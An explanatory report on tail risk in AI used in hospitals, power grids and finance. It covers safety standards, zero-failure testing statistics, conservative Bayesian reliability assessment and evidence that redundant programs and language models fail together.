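# Tail risk and rare-event safety of AI in healthcare, infrastructure and finance

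## Why rare failures dominate risk in critical sectors

Tail risk is the part of a system's total expected harm that comes from rare, very severe outcomes. It matters little for many uses of artificial intelligence. A film recommender, for example, does its harm through frequent small mistakes, which ordinary testing finds. But in hospitals, power grids and financial markets, one failure in a million uses can do more harm than all the small errors combined, and a developer who tests a system on a few thousand cases will almost certainly never see it. The study of such failures draws on safety engineering, statistics and bank regulation, whose practitioners were setting limits on the probability of disaster long before hospitals used neural networks.

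### Hazards, demands and failure rates

Safety engineers distinguish harm from a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Examples include an order for ten times the intended dose in a hospital's computer, a transmission line carrying more current than it can bear, and a trading program holding a position its owner cannot afford. Nobody has been harmed yet, and someone may still correct the hazard, as when a pharmacist catches the wrong dose. Severity is the size of the harm that results if nobody corrects the hazard.

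*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity ...". This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product safety standards. The paper also cites an older definition by Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario is necessary because it specifies what the likelihood refers to.

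A demand is an occasion on which a system has to act, such as a scan to read, an order to check or a fault on a line to isolate. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from real use. A controller that runs continuously, such as one that holds a generator at a steady speed, has no separate demands to count, so engineers use dangerous failures per hour instead.

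The words "real use" matter in that definition because a failure probability is an average over a mix of cases, and it changes when the mix changes. Suppose that software for reading scans fails on half the scans of one unusual kind and makes no errors on any others. If one scan in 10,000 is of that kind, the probability of failure on demand is 1 in 20,000. In a children's hospital where one scan in 100 is of that kind, the same software has a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 200.

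This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system meets in use and those its developers trained or tested it on. A record cold spell causes the same problem for a forecast of electricity demand, as does a sudden rise in interest rates for a credit model trained on data from a decade of low rates. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can avoid the problem by inspecting a system's design. Training fits a model's internal structure to data, so nobody has a full description of its logic, and observing it in a laboratory is unlikely to establish how it will behave elsewhere. Their argument concerns advanced AI and applies less to a small statistical model whose few coefficients an engineer can read.

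### Two sums

Take two tools in one hospital. A letter sorter fails once in 100 uses, and each failure costs 1 unit, say a few minutes of a clerk's time. A dose checker fails once in a million uses, and each failure costs 100,000 units. Expected loss per use is probability multiplied by cost:

- Letter sorter: 1/100 × 1 = 0.01
- Dose checker: 1/1,000,000 × 100,000 = 0.1

The dose checker is right 99.9999% of the time and the letter sorter 99%, yet the dose checker has ten times the expected loss. Ranking them by accuracy would make the dose checker look safer, although it is expected to do more harm. Touzet and colleagues make a related criticism of AI evaluation in general. They say that public attempts to estimate risk largely stop at measuring what a model can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate.

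Risk also depends on volume. An error rate of one in a million produces 100 failures a year, about two a week, if a system is used 100 million times a year. A hospital that used the system 50,000 times a year would expect one failure in twenty years, and its staff could reasonably treat it as a freak event. Seeing all 100 failures in a year would require combining the records of 2,000 such hospitals.

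Both sums assign each failure a fixed loss, but real failures rarely have one. A loss distribution has a heavy tail when extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average or the total. Suppose that power cuts twice as large happen half as often. Then every doubling in size adds the same amount to the expected total, so cuts that hit one to two million homes contribute as much as those that hit one to two thousand. If cuts twice as large happen more than half as often, the largest ones contribute most of the total. In that case, an average taken over a few quiet years will usually be too low, because it leaves out the events that make up most of the true average. The time a radiologist takes to read a scan has no such tail, because no scan takes a thousand times as long as a typical one. A system can have tail risk without a heavy tail, like the dose checker, whose failures all cause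 the same loss, but a heavy tail makes the risk much harder to measure.

### What sets these sectors apart

Measuring risk by expected loss assumes that later gains can make up for earlier harm. An online shop can earn back the money it loses on a bad price, but a million correct doses do nothing for a patient who has already died of an overdose. For banks, the irreversible event is insolvency, and bank capital rules are built around it. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee, the body of supervisors that drafts international bank rules, separates expected losses from unexpected ones. Banks treat expected losses as a cost of business and cover them through loan prices and provisions. They hold capital against unexpected losses because a bank that runs out of capital in a bad year may not survive to earn the money back in good years.

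Grids and markets are also tightly coupled, so a local fault spreads before anyone can step in. Supply on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment. When a line drops out, its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines. If that overloads them, automatic protection disconnects them too, and the failure can cascade. In a market, a forced sale lowers the price, which can breach another firm's loss limit and force it to sell as well. Medicine is less tightly coupled, since a misread scan in one ward does not cause the next patient's scan to go wrong.

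A shared supplier can expose many hospitals to the same fault at once, which makes the worst years much worse even if the average stays the same. If 500 hospitals each run dosing software with a 1% chance per year of a serious hidden fault, the expected number affected is five a year, whether they use 500 unrelated products or all share one. With unrelated products, the number affected in any year is nearly always below a dozen, whereas a shared product affects no hospitals in 99 years out of 100 and all 500 in the remaining year.

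In its note, the Basel Committee makes the same point about loans by comparing two portfolios with the same expected losses. Large companies' fortunes follow the general economy, so they default together and losses spike. Households tend to default for unrelated reasons, so losses on their loans stay near the average. When many institutions install the same model, their errors become more likely to occur together, as corporate defaults do.

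### What AI does in these sectors in 2026

A model's error leads to harm more directly when the model acts by itself than when it advises a person. Most AI in medicine gives advice. It moves a scan with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's list, warns nurses of possible sepsis, or drafts a note for a doctor to sign. A few products act by themselves. Some eye-screening systems for people with diabetes return a result without a doctor reading the image, and some insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes, though many of those pumps run conventional control algorithms rather than learned models.

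The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two forecasting tools in use. They predict how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. The forecasts average several models, and ERCOT adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather, which is a sensible response to distribution shift. ERCOT was still developing a detector for faulty market prices, and staff were relying on fixed rules that could leave some errors undiscovered for over six months.

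The inventory lists uses closer to control only as possibilities. ERCOT says language models might one day recommend emergency steps, such as cutting off some customers, but notes that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. The Texas tools therefore only advise operators, but they can still cause harm, because an operator who trusts a wrong forecast may hold too little reserve when it is needed. The inventory also covers only one operator, so it may not represent the industry.

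Software has the most freedom to act on its own in finance. Fraud filters block card payments without human involvement, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could read them. Lending may be only partly automated, with a scoring model deciding small loans and staff handling larger ones.

### The sectors' own yardsticks

Engineers and regulators in these fields set their standards for "safe enough" well before the current wave of AI, and the standards differ in kind as well as strictness. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else.

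**Industrial control.** IEC 61508 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, such as those that shut down a boiler or stop a press. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces the target ranges for these levels, which depend on how the function is used. A low-demand function is needed no more than once a year, as with a household smoke alarm, while a high-demand function is needed more often. A continuous-mode function keeps the equipment safe at all times, and Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives furnace burner control and fly-by-wire flight controls as examples.

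| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). At one demand a year, one failure per 10,000 demands is about one failure per 100 million hours. This conversion assumes that demands are rare, so the per-demand figure is misleading for a busy AI system. A scan reader that fails once in 10,000 demands is at the boundary of the strictest level in the low-demand column, but if it reads 200 scans a day, it fails about every 50 days.

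Engineers calculate these figures from random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. A neural network's mistakes are software errors, for which the standard prescribes development methods but no failure rate.

Power grid planners follow a basic rule called N-1, which requires a grid with N elements in service to keep working after the loss of any one line, transformer or generator. In North America, the rule is part of *TPL-001-5.1 — Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a standard from NERC, the continent's grid reliability body. According to Texas RE (2024), the standard became enforceable on 1 July 2023. Planners work through a list of events, and they must also study the loss of a single element under the conditions they expect during known outages.

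The guarantee has exceptions. Under the previous version of the standard, planners could count on cutting off customers after a single loss only "in limited circumstances", according to the federal notice *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards*. The rule was weaker for double losses: the table of events in that version, *Standard TPL-001-4 — Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, allowed planners to cut off customers when two adjacent circuits on the same towers failed together.

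The N-1 criterion, which requires a power grid to survive the loss of any single element, does not use probabilities. A planner needs to know only that the grid survives when a transformer fails, not how often transformers fail, which is a great advantage when failure data are scarce. But the criterion guarantees survival only for the failures on the planner's list. Failures of an AI controller with authority over many generators would fit that list poorly, because one wrong output could take out several elements at once.

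**Banks.** The Basel Committee's capital formula has a confidence level "fixed at 99.9%". The note explains that a bank should suffer losses larger than its capital "on average once in a thousand years". (Risk managers call the loss at that threshold value at risk.) The formula first converts a loan's ordinary default rate into the rate for a one-in-a-thousand bad year:

bad-year default rate = N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ]

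PD is the average yearly probability of default, and R measures how closely borrowers follow the general economy. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. When PD is 1%, the Committee's R of 0.04 for credit-card-type lending gives a bad-year default rate of about 4%. For large companies, its formula gives an R of about 0.19 and a bad-year rate of about 14%. The average default rate is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from borrowers defaulting together.

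The Basel Committee chose a level as high as 99.9% partly to protect against errors in banks' own estimates and in the model, so the figure should not be read as a measured frequency of bank failure. The Committee still lists the note as current, and its present rule, the *IRB approach*, in force since January 2022, also targets unexpected losses.

**Medicine.** ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses Guide 51's definition of risk and sets no numerical limit. The manufacturer estimates the severity and probability of each harm, often on a grid with a few levels for each, and compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. If it cannot estimate a probability, it must list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those.

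This flexibility suits a field that covers both bandages and pacemakers, but it can also obscure how many rare failures occur. If the lowest probability grade on a manufacturer's grid is "less than one in a million uses", a product used 100 million times a year can fall in that grade and still fail almost 100 times a year.

For comparison, under European aircraft certification rules, an "extremely improbable" failure condition has an average probability per flight hour "of the order of 1 × 10⁻⁹ or less", as reproduced by Sofema Aviation (2024), a training firm. One in a billion per hour is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

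The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the one-in-a-billion figure to past accident rates and an assumed number of failure conditions. Aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours. Regulators set a target of less than one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could kill, and divided the target by 100 to get a limit for each condition.

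Aviation regulators do not rely on probability alone. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, refers to a no-single-failure requirement, which is similar to N-1. It also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability analysis because evacuations vary too much to determine the odds. The FAA instead asks for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations for that equipment. Much of the AI in hospitals and markets faces conditions at least as varied as those in an evacuation.

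### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the dose checker, the main claim might be that the residual risk (the risk that remains after all protections are counted) is acceptable when the software checks orders for adult inpatients and a pharmacist reviews its alerts. Smaller claims about the error rate, the pharmacist and the limits on dose support the main claim, each with its own evidence. Because the setting is part of the claim, using the software on a children's ward would require a new argument. Touzet and colleagues caution that a safety case does not aim to map every route to harm or to estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and they want developers to build a separate risk model that feeds into it. Without that model, the evidence may be sound but cover only the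 hazards the developer happened to think of.

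## What failure-free testing can prove

The most direct evidence that a system rarely fails is a long run of tests without a failure. Such a run puts an upper limit on the probability of failure, and longer runs lower that limit, but no run can prove that the probability is zero.

Software can have a failure probability even though a program that fails on one input will normally fail on it every time. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that the uncertainty comes from the inputs, because nobody knows when real use will next produce one that triggers a fault. A language model that picks its words partly at random adds a second source of uncertainty.

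### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. If demands are independent, the system gets through one of them with probability 1 − p, and through n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean demands, the tester asks how large p could be before such a run would be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the largest p still compatible with the record satisfies

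(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n demands without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails on at most 3/n of demands. A limit of one failure in 10,000 demands therefore requires about 30,000 failure-free demands. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so Littlewood gives 4,600 failure-free demands for a limit of one in 1,000 and 46,000 for one in 10,000.

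The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above one in 10,000 would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes is 95% likely to have a failure rate at or below that limit, because this also depends on how reliable it was likely to be before the test.

Good systems can fail the test too. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands fails a tenth as often as claimed, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 demands. After one failure, the tester needs about 47,000 demands in total to support the same claim.

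*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the exact formula, N = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p) for confidence c, to software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. Showing with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 5%, 0.5% or 0.2% of minors takes about 60, 600 or 1,500 test subjects, respectively. The dose checker described earlier, with its failure rate of one in a million, would need three million orders without a failure, which is 60 years of orders at a hospital that places 50,000 a year. These counts only put an upper bound on one system's failure rate, and showing that the rate is lower than a doctor's takes even larger samples.

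### What has to hold for the rule to work

The rule of three is valid if the test demands represent real use and are independent of one another, the system stays the same throughout, and the testers recognise every failure. All of these conditions are hard to meet for AI products.

A test is representative if each kind of case turns up as often as it does in real use. The scan reader described earlier fails on half the scans of one unusual kind. At a hospital where one scan in 10,000 is of that kind, 30,000 test scans will include about three, and the software has a 22% chance of passing all 30,000. The resulting claim of at most one failure in 10,000 is true at that hospital, but in the children's hospital, where such scans are far more common, the failure rate is 50 times higher than claimed. Littlewood warned in 2000 that testers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment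 by running it in another.

The rule still holds when some cases are harder than others, provided testers draw them at random from real use. In that case, p is an average over easy and hard cases. The rule may not hold for real use if testers choose the mix themselves, as Ivrissimtzis and colleagues did in simulated tests with equal numbers of subjects for each year of age from 12 to 17. They treat the formula as a rule of thumb because real age estimators do not have the same failure probability for every subject.

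Test results aren't independent when errors come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how the conditions of use can drift into a region of inputs that the software handles badly and stay there for a while. Suppose a hospital checks a sepsis alarm on 30,000 hourly readings from only 250 patients. If the alarm gets either all of a patient's readings right or all of them wrong, the record contains only 250 independent demands. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3/250, or 1.2%, which is 120 times higher than it would be for 30,000 independent readings. A trading program's record of millions of orders has the same weakness if they all come from one calm year.

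On a cautious view, a model update sets the count back to zero. Littlewood notes that a bad fix can add any amount of unreliability, and the record from before the fix gives no information about the fix's effect. He recommends treating the repaired program as a new one. This is more important for a neural network, because retraining can change its output on every input, whereas a programmer's patch may change only a few lines. A scan reader that handles 200 scans a day needs 150 days to collect 30,000 clean demands. If the vendor updates the model every 90 days, the count never passes 18,000, and the limit never gets below one in 6,000.

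The vendor can catch up faster by running each new version on stored scans, but only if its developers avoid tuning the model to those scans. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set their software's age cut-off after the test, at the lowest value that caught every minor in the test set, which they acknowledge could make the result optimistic. Retraining a large model until it passes is much worse, because a model with enough parameters can fit the test set and still fail elsewhere.

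Failures that nobody notices count as successes. If reviewers recognise only half of all failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 6/n instead of 3/n. A pharmacist can check a dose against a reference table at once, but a missed tumour may take a year to come to light, and a small error in a machine-written summary of a patient's notes may never do so.

### A million years of testing

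Testing would take far too long to demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the test time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a test of a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. By the rule of three, a failure-free test at 95% confidence would take three times as long.

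Butler and Finelli concluded that developers could not avoid the wait by recording how a program improves as they remove bugs and projecting the trend. In data from six programs, one program's trend reached the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years. They reached the same conclusion about systems that vote among separately written programs. Littlewood explains the slowdown with data on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years. Debugging tends to remove the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones, which are the ones that matter for tail risk.

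There is an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as

test time = R × K × t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in real use, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the allowed probability of failure. A flight computer takes at least ten inputs a second. If a system acts once an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same one-in-a-billion target needs about 32 years of testing. If it acts once a day, the target needs only about 1.3 years.

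They add that the application fixes K, that slow systems usually do more computing per input, and that someone has to judge whether each answer is right. This last requirement is a severe obstacle for AI. Those 1.3 years of testing contain about 417 million cases, and a specialist judging one per minute would need nearly 800 years without a break.

Most medical, grid and market uses have looser targets than a flight computer. Whether testing them is practical depends on whether testers can replay stored cases quickly and already know the right answers. Eye screening for diabetes meets both conditions well, because each patient is one demand and image archives can include specialists' diagnoses. Collecting 30,000 such images is expensive but possible. Card fraud filters also have millions of past payments to replay, but the bank often never learns whether a payment it blocked was legitimate.

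Grid forecasts are also quick to replay and can be checked against meter readings, but there is too little history. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so a record of daily forecasts with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 1,200 at best. Neighbouring days have similar weather, so the real limit is higher.

Replay does not work when the system's actions change what happens next. An insulin pump's dose affects the next glucose reading, and a large trading program's orders move the price, so a recording cannot show what would have followed a different decision. Testers then need a simulator or live operation. For a pump in live operation, the rule of three applies to hours instead of demands. Demonstrating a limit of one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, takes 30 million failure-free hours, which 3,400 patients would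 accumulate in a year. A controller for large generators might exist in only ten copies, which would need over 340 years. The trading program places many orders but may meet a market crash only once in several years, so its failure-free record would contain little evidence of how it behaves in one.

### What a clean record adds to prior belief

Testing need not carry the whole burden if engineers already have good reasons to trust a design. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence a clean record can justify. Littlewood restates their result: a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t₀ hours. If the assessor starts with no view about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

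t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A 99% chance of getting through the coming year therefore takes 99 clean years.

A strong prior belief changes the answer, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief rather than on the test. Suppose one engineer thinks a controller fails once in a million hours and another thinks it fails once in a billion. The controller then runs for 10,000 hours, a little over a year, without failure. The first engineer's estimate implied a 99% chance of that outcome, and the second's implied 99.999%. These chances are so close that the test is only weak evidence for the second estimate, so anyone convinced of it after the test must have been nearly convinced beforehand.

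The quality of the development process is a weak basis for such a belief. Littlewood found surprisingly little data linking development methods to reliability in use. Even good data would describe the average project, and the one in question may be less reliable than average.

He describes how experts decided what reliability to claim for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The experts had evidence from the development process, code analysis and intensive tests, though the tests did not represent real demands. They agreed that this evidence supported a claim of no better than one failure in 1,000 demands. Engineers re-examined the safety case for the wider plant and found that this was sufficient. They tested the software statistically on a large scale only after the station had its licence.

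### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine prior belief with a test record. The assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of p (the prior), and Bayes' rule shifts it towards the values that make the test results most likely. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, however, and an arbitrary choice can make the result too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a few partial beliefs. It uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest confidence after the tests.

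In an example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 75% confident that p is at most one in 100,000. The requirement is one in 10,000. The assessor says nothing about how belief is spread within each range, so the method fills in the gaps as unfavourably as it can. It places the whole 75% at exactly one in 100,000, the value within that range that makes a clean record least likely. It places the other 25% just above one in 10,000, where the system breaks the requirement but still has the best possible chance of passing the tests. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule gives

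confidence = 0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

This comes to 88% after 10,000 tests, 95% after about 20,500 and 98% after 30,000. An assessor who began at 10% instead of 75% would need about 57,000 tests to reach 95%.

The assessor also has to have some confidence that the system is better than the requirement. If the 75% applied only to "at most one in 10,000", the method would place all the belief at practically the same point. Both halves of the formula would then shrink together, and confidence would stay at 75% however long the tests went on.

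Few AI systems will get through tens of thousands of demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to records that contain failures. They compared it with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, on the claim that a system had a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. In the conservative method, the assessor states only how much belief falls on values of p below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. These amounts match the uniform prior, so the difference in the results comes entirely from what the assessor leaves unspecified.

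| Failures on record | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

After a failure, the assessor needs at least three ranges for the failure probability p. With only two, the worst prior places all the belief in the lower range at p = 0, which the failure rules out, and all the belief in the upper range at p = 1, where the software always fails. The guaranteed chance of future success is then zero, however many successes are on record. The assessor must therefore have grounds to believe that the software is very good but imperfect. The ranges must also be fine enough, because with some boundaries, no number of further successes can support the claim after a single failure.

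These results complicate the advice to restart the count after a fix. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 finding by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, keeping the failure requires 9,229 demands in total. Restarting requires 4,602 clean demands after the fix. The failure must have come within the first 4,602 demands, so the total is at most 9,204. A careful assessor could insist on both counts, because restarting protects against a fix that broke something else and keeping the failure protects against a fix that did nothing.

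### When more clean tests lower confidence

All of these calculations treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for doubt about this assumption by adding one unknown to the model, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If it equals p, the probability that any single test fails, the tests are independent. If it is higher, results cluster. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first. A system with a failure probability just above one in 10,000 then has about a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

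They gave three assessors different priors and a 5% suspicion of clustering. In each case, conservative confidence rose with the first clean tests, reached a peak and then fell towards zero. The earlier example shows the same pattern if the assessor moves just one percentage point of belief to the possibility that results cluster:

| Clean tests | Confidence, tests certainly independent | Confidence, 1% suspicion of clustering |
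|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Confidence falls because the cautious reading of "at most one in 100,000" is exactly one in 100,000, and a system that fails that often would almost never pass a million independent tests. A clean record is almost certain if the results are clustered, so clustering becomes the better explanation. In practice, the testers may have drawn cases that were too easy, or the checking procedure may be missing failures.

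The fall does not happen if the assessor has some confidence that the software contains no faults. With 75% confidence in perfection and the same 1% suspicion, confidence would level off at about 98.7%. Salako and Zhao consider some confidence in perfection reasonable for a simple reactor protection system but not for self-driving cars, because their software relies on imperfect machine learning. The same objection applies to a neural network that reads scans. A few isolated failures can help such a system because they show that its results do not simply repeat. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, but only after many more tests.

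The falling figures are worst cases, and a real assessor who saw a million tests without a failure would probably revise their original beliefs. But in this example, extra tests stop helping after about 55,000. After that, a developer would do better to pay a second team to check how the testers chose the cases and judged the answers.

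## Whether backups and human reviewers fail independently

Showing by testing that one component has a failure rate of one in a million usually takes too long, so engineers combine several protections so that harm follows only if all of them fail on the same occasion. For example, a second program might check the first, and a pharmacist might check both. The system's failure rate then depends on how often the protections fail together, which is much harder to establish than how often each one fails alone.

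### Two channels and a shared cause

Engineers call each separate protection a channel. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as an out-of-date drug table from which both programs read their dose limits. That cause alone produces a joint failure once in 10,000 demands. The other failures coincide by chance less than once in a million demands, so the total is

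1/10,000 + (9/10,000)² ≈ 1/10,000

The pair is about 100 times less reliable than the first calculation suggested. The reason is common-cause failure, in which one cause makes supposedly separate protections fail together. Adding a third channel that reads the same drug table would barely improve reliability.

Channels can also fail together without sharing a defect, because some cases are hard for any system. Suppose that 1% of scans are unusually faint, and that each of two scan readers misses a tenth of those and nothing else. Each reader fails once in 1,000 scans overall. Even if their misses on the faint scans are independent, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all scans, or one in 10,000. A third reader of the same quality would cut the rate to one in 100,000.

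### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Running two copies of one program gives no protection against its bugs, because both copies contain them. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Advocates of this method expected separate teams to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

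Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

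Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was seven in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle reasoning errors. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. In checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, as every common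 fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's originators, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied casual classroom programming on a small problem, with too little testing. In their own later study, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

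In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults cannot establish independence. They found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. That experiment used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part, but the researchers still rejected independence. This result is better evidence than either side's opinion of student programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for their particular problem, and said that other programs might behave differently.

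AI coding agents have made Knight and Leveson's experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200-case screen. In a million further cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, against about 115 expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous, whereas Knight and Leveson had blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis.

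### Why experiments cannot confirm independence

Both experiments could detect shared failures because the programs failed fairly often. Butler and Finelli showed why the same check is impractical at the failure rates that aviation requires. They considered three programs that vote, each with probability p of failing on an input. The system fails if at least two of them do, so with independent failures

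P(system fails) = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a million, the system fails about three times in a trillion inputs. Without independence, the chance that programs A and B both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)]

Testing each program alone shows how likely the system would be to fail if the programs failed independently. The effect of dependence can be estimated only from evidence about joint failures. To meet a system target of one in a billion, every pair of programs must fail together less often than that, and showing this directly takes as much testing as the whole system would have needed.

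In one example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours. A team that tested for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no coincident failure. If the team concluded that the programs fail independently, it would claim a system failure rate of three in 10 billion hours, over 300 times lower than the true rate. An experiment can therefore refute independence when failure rates are moderate, but it cannot confirm independence when they are very low.

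Many hospital uses have looser failure targets, so testers can treat a scan reader and its backup as one system, without having to show that the two fail independently. If the pair handles 30,000 representative demands without a joint failure, the rule of three supports an upper limit of one joint failure per 10,000 demands.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

A hospital could use one company's model to check another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models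 and had more options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models agreed on their errors more often when they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that similarity rises with capability, in every subject of a broad test. One possible reason is that better models miss only the hardest questions, and these often have one especially tempting wrong answer.

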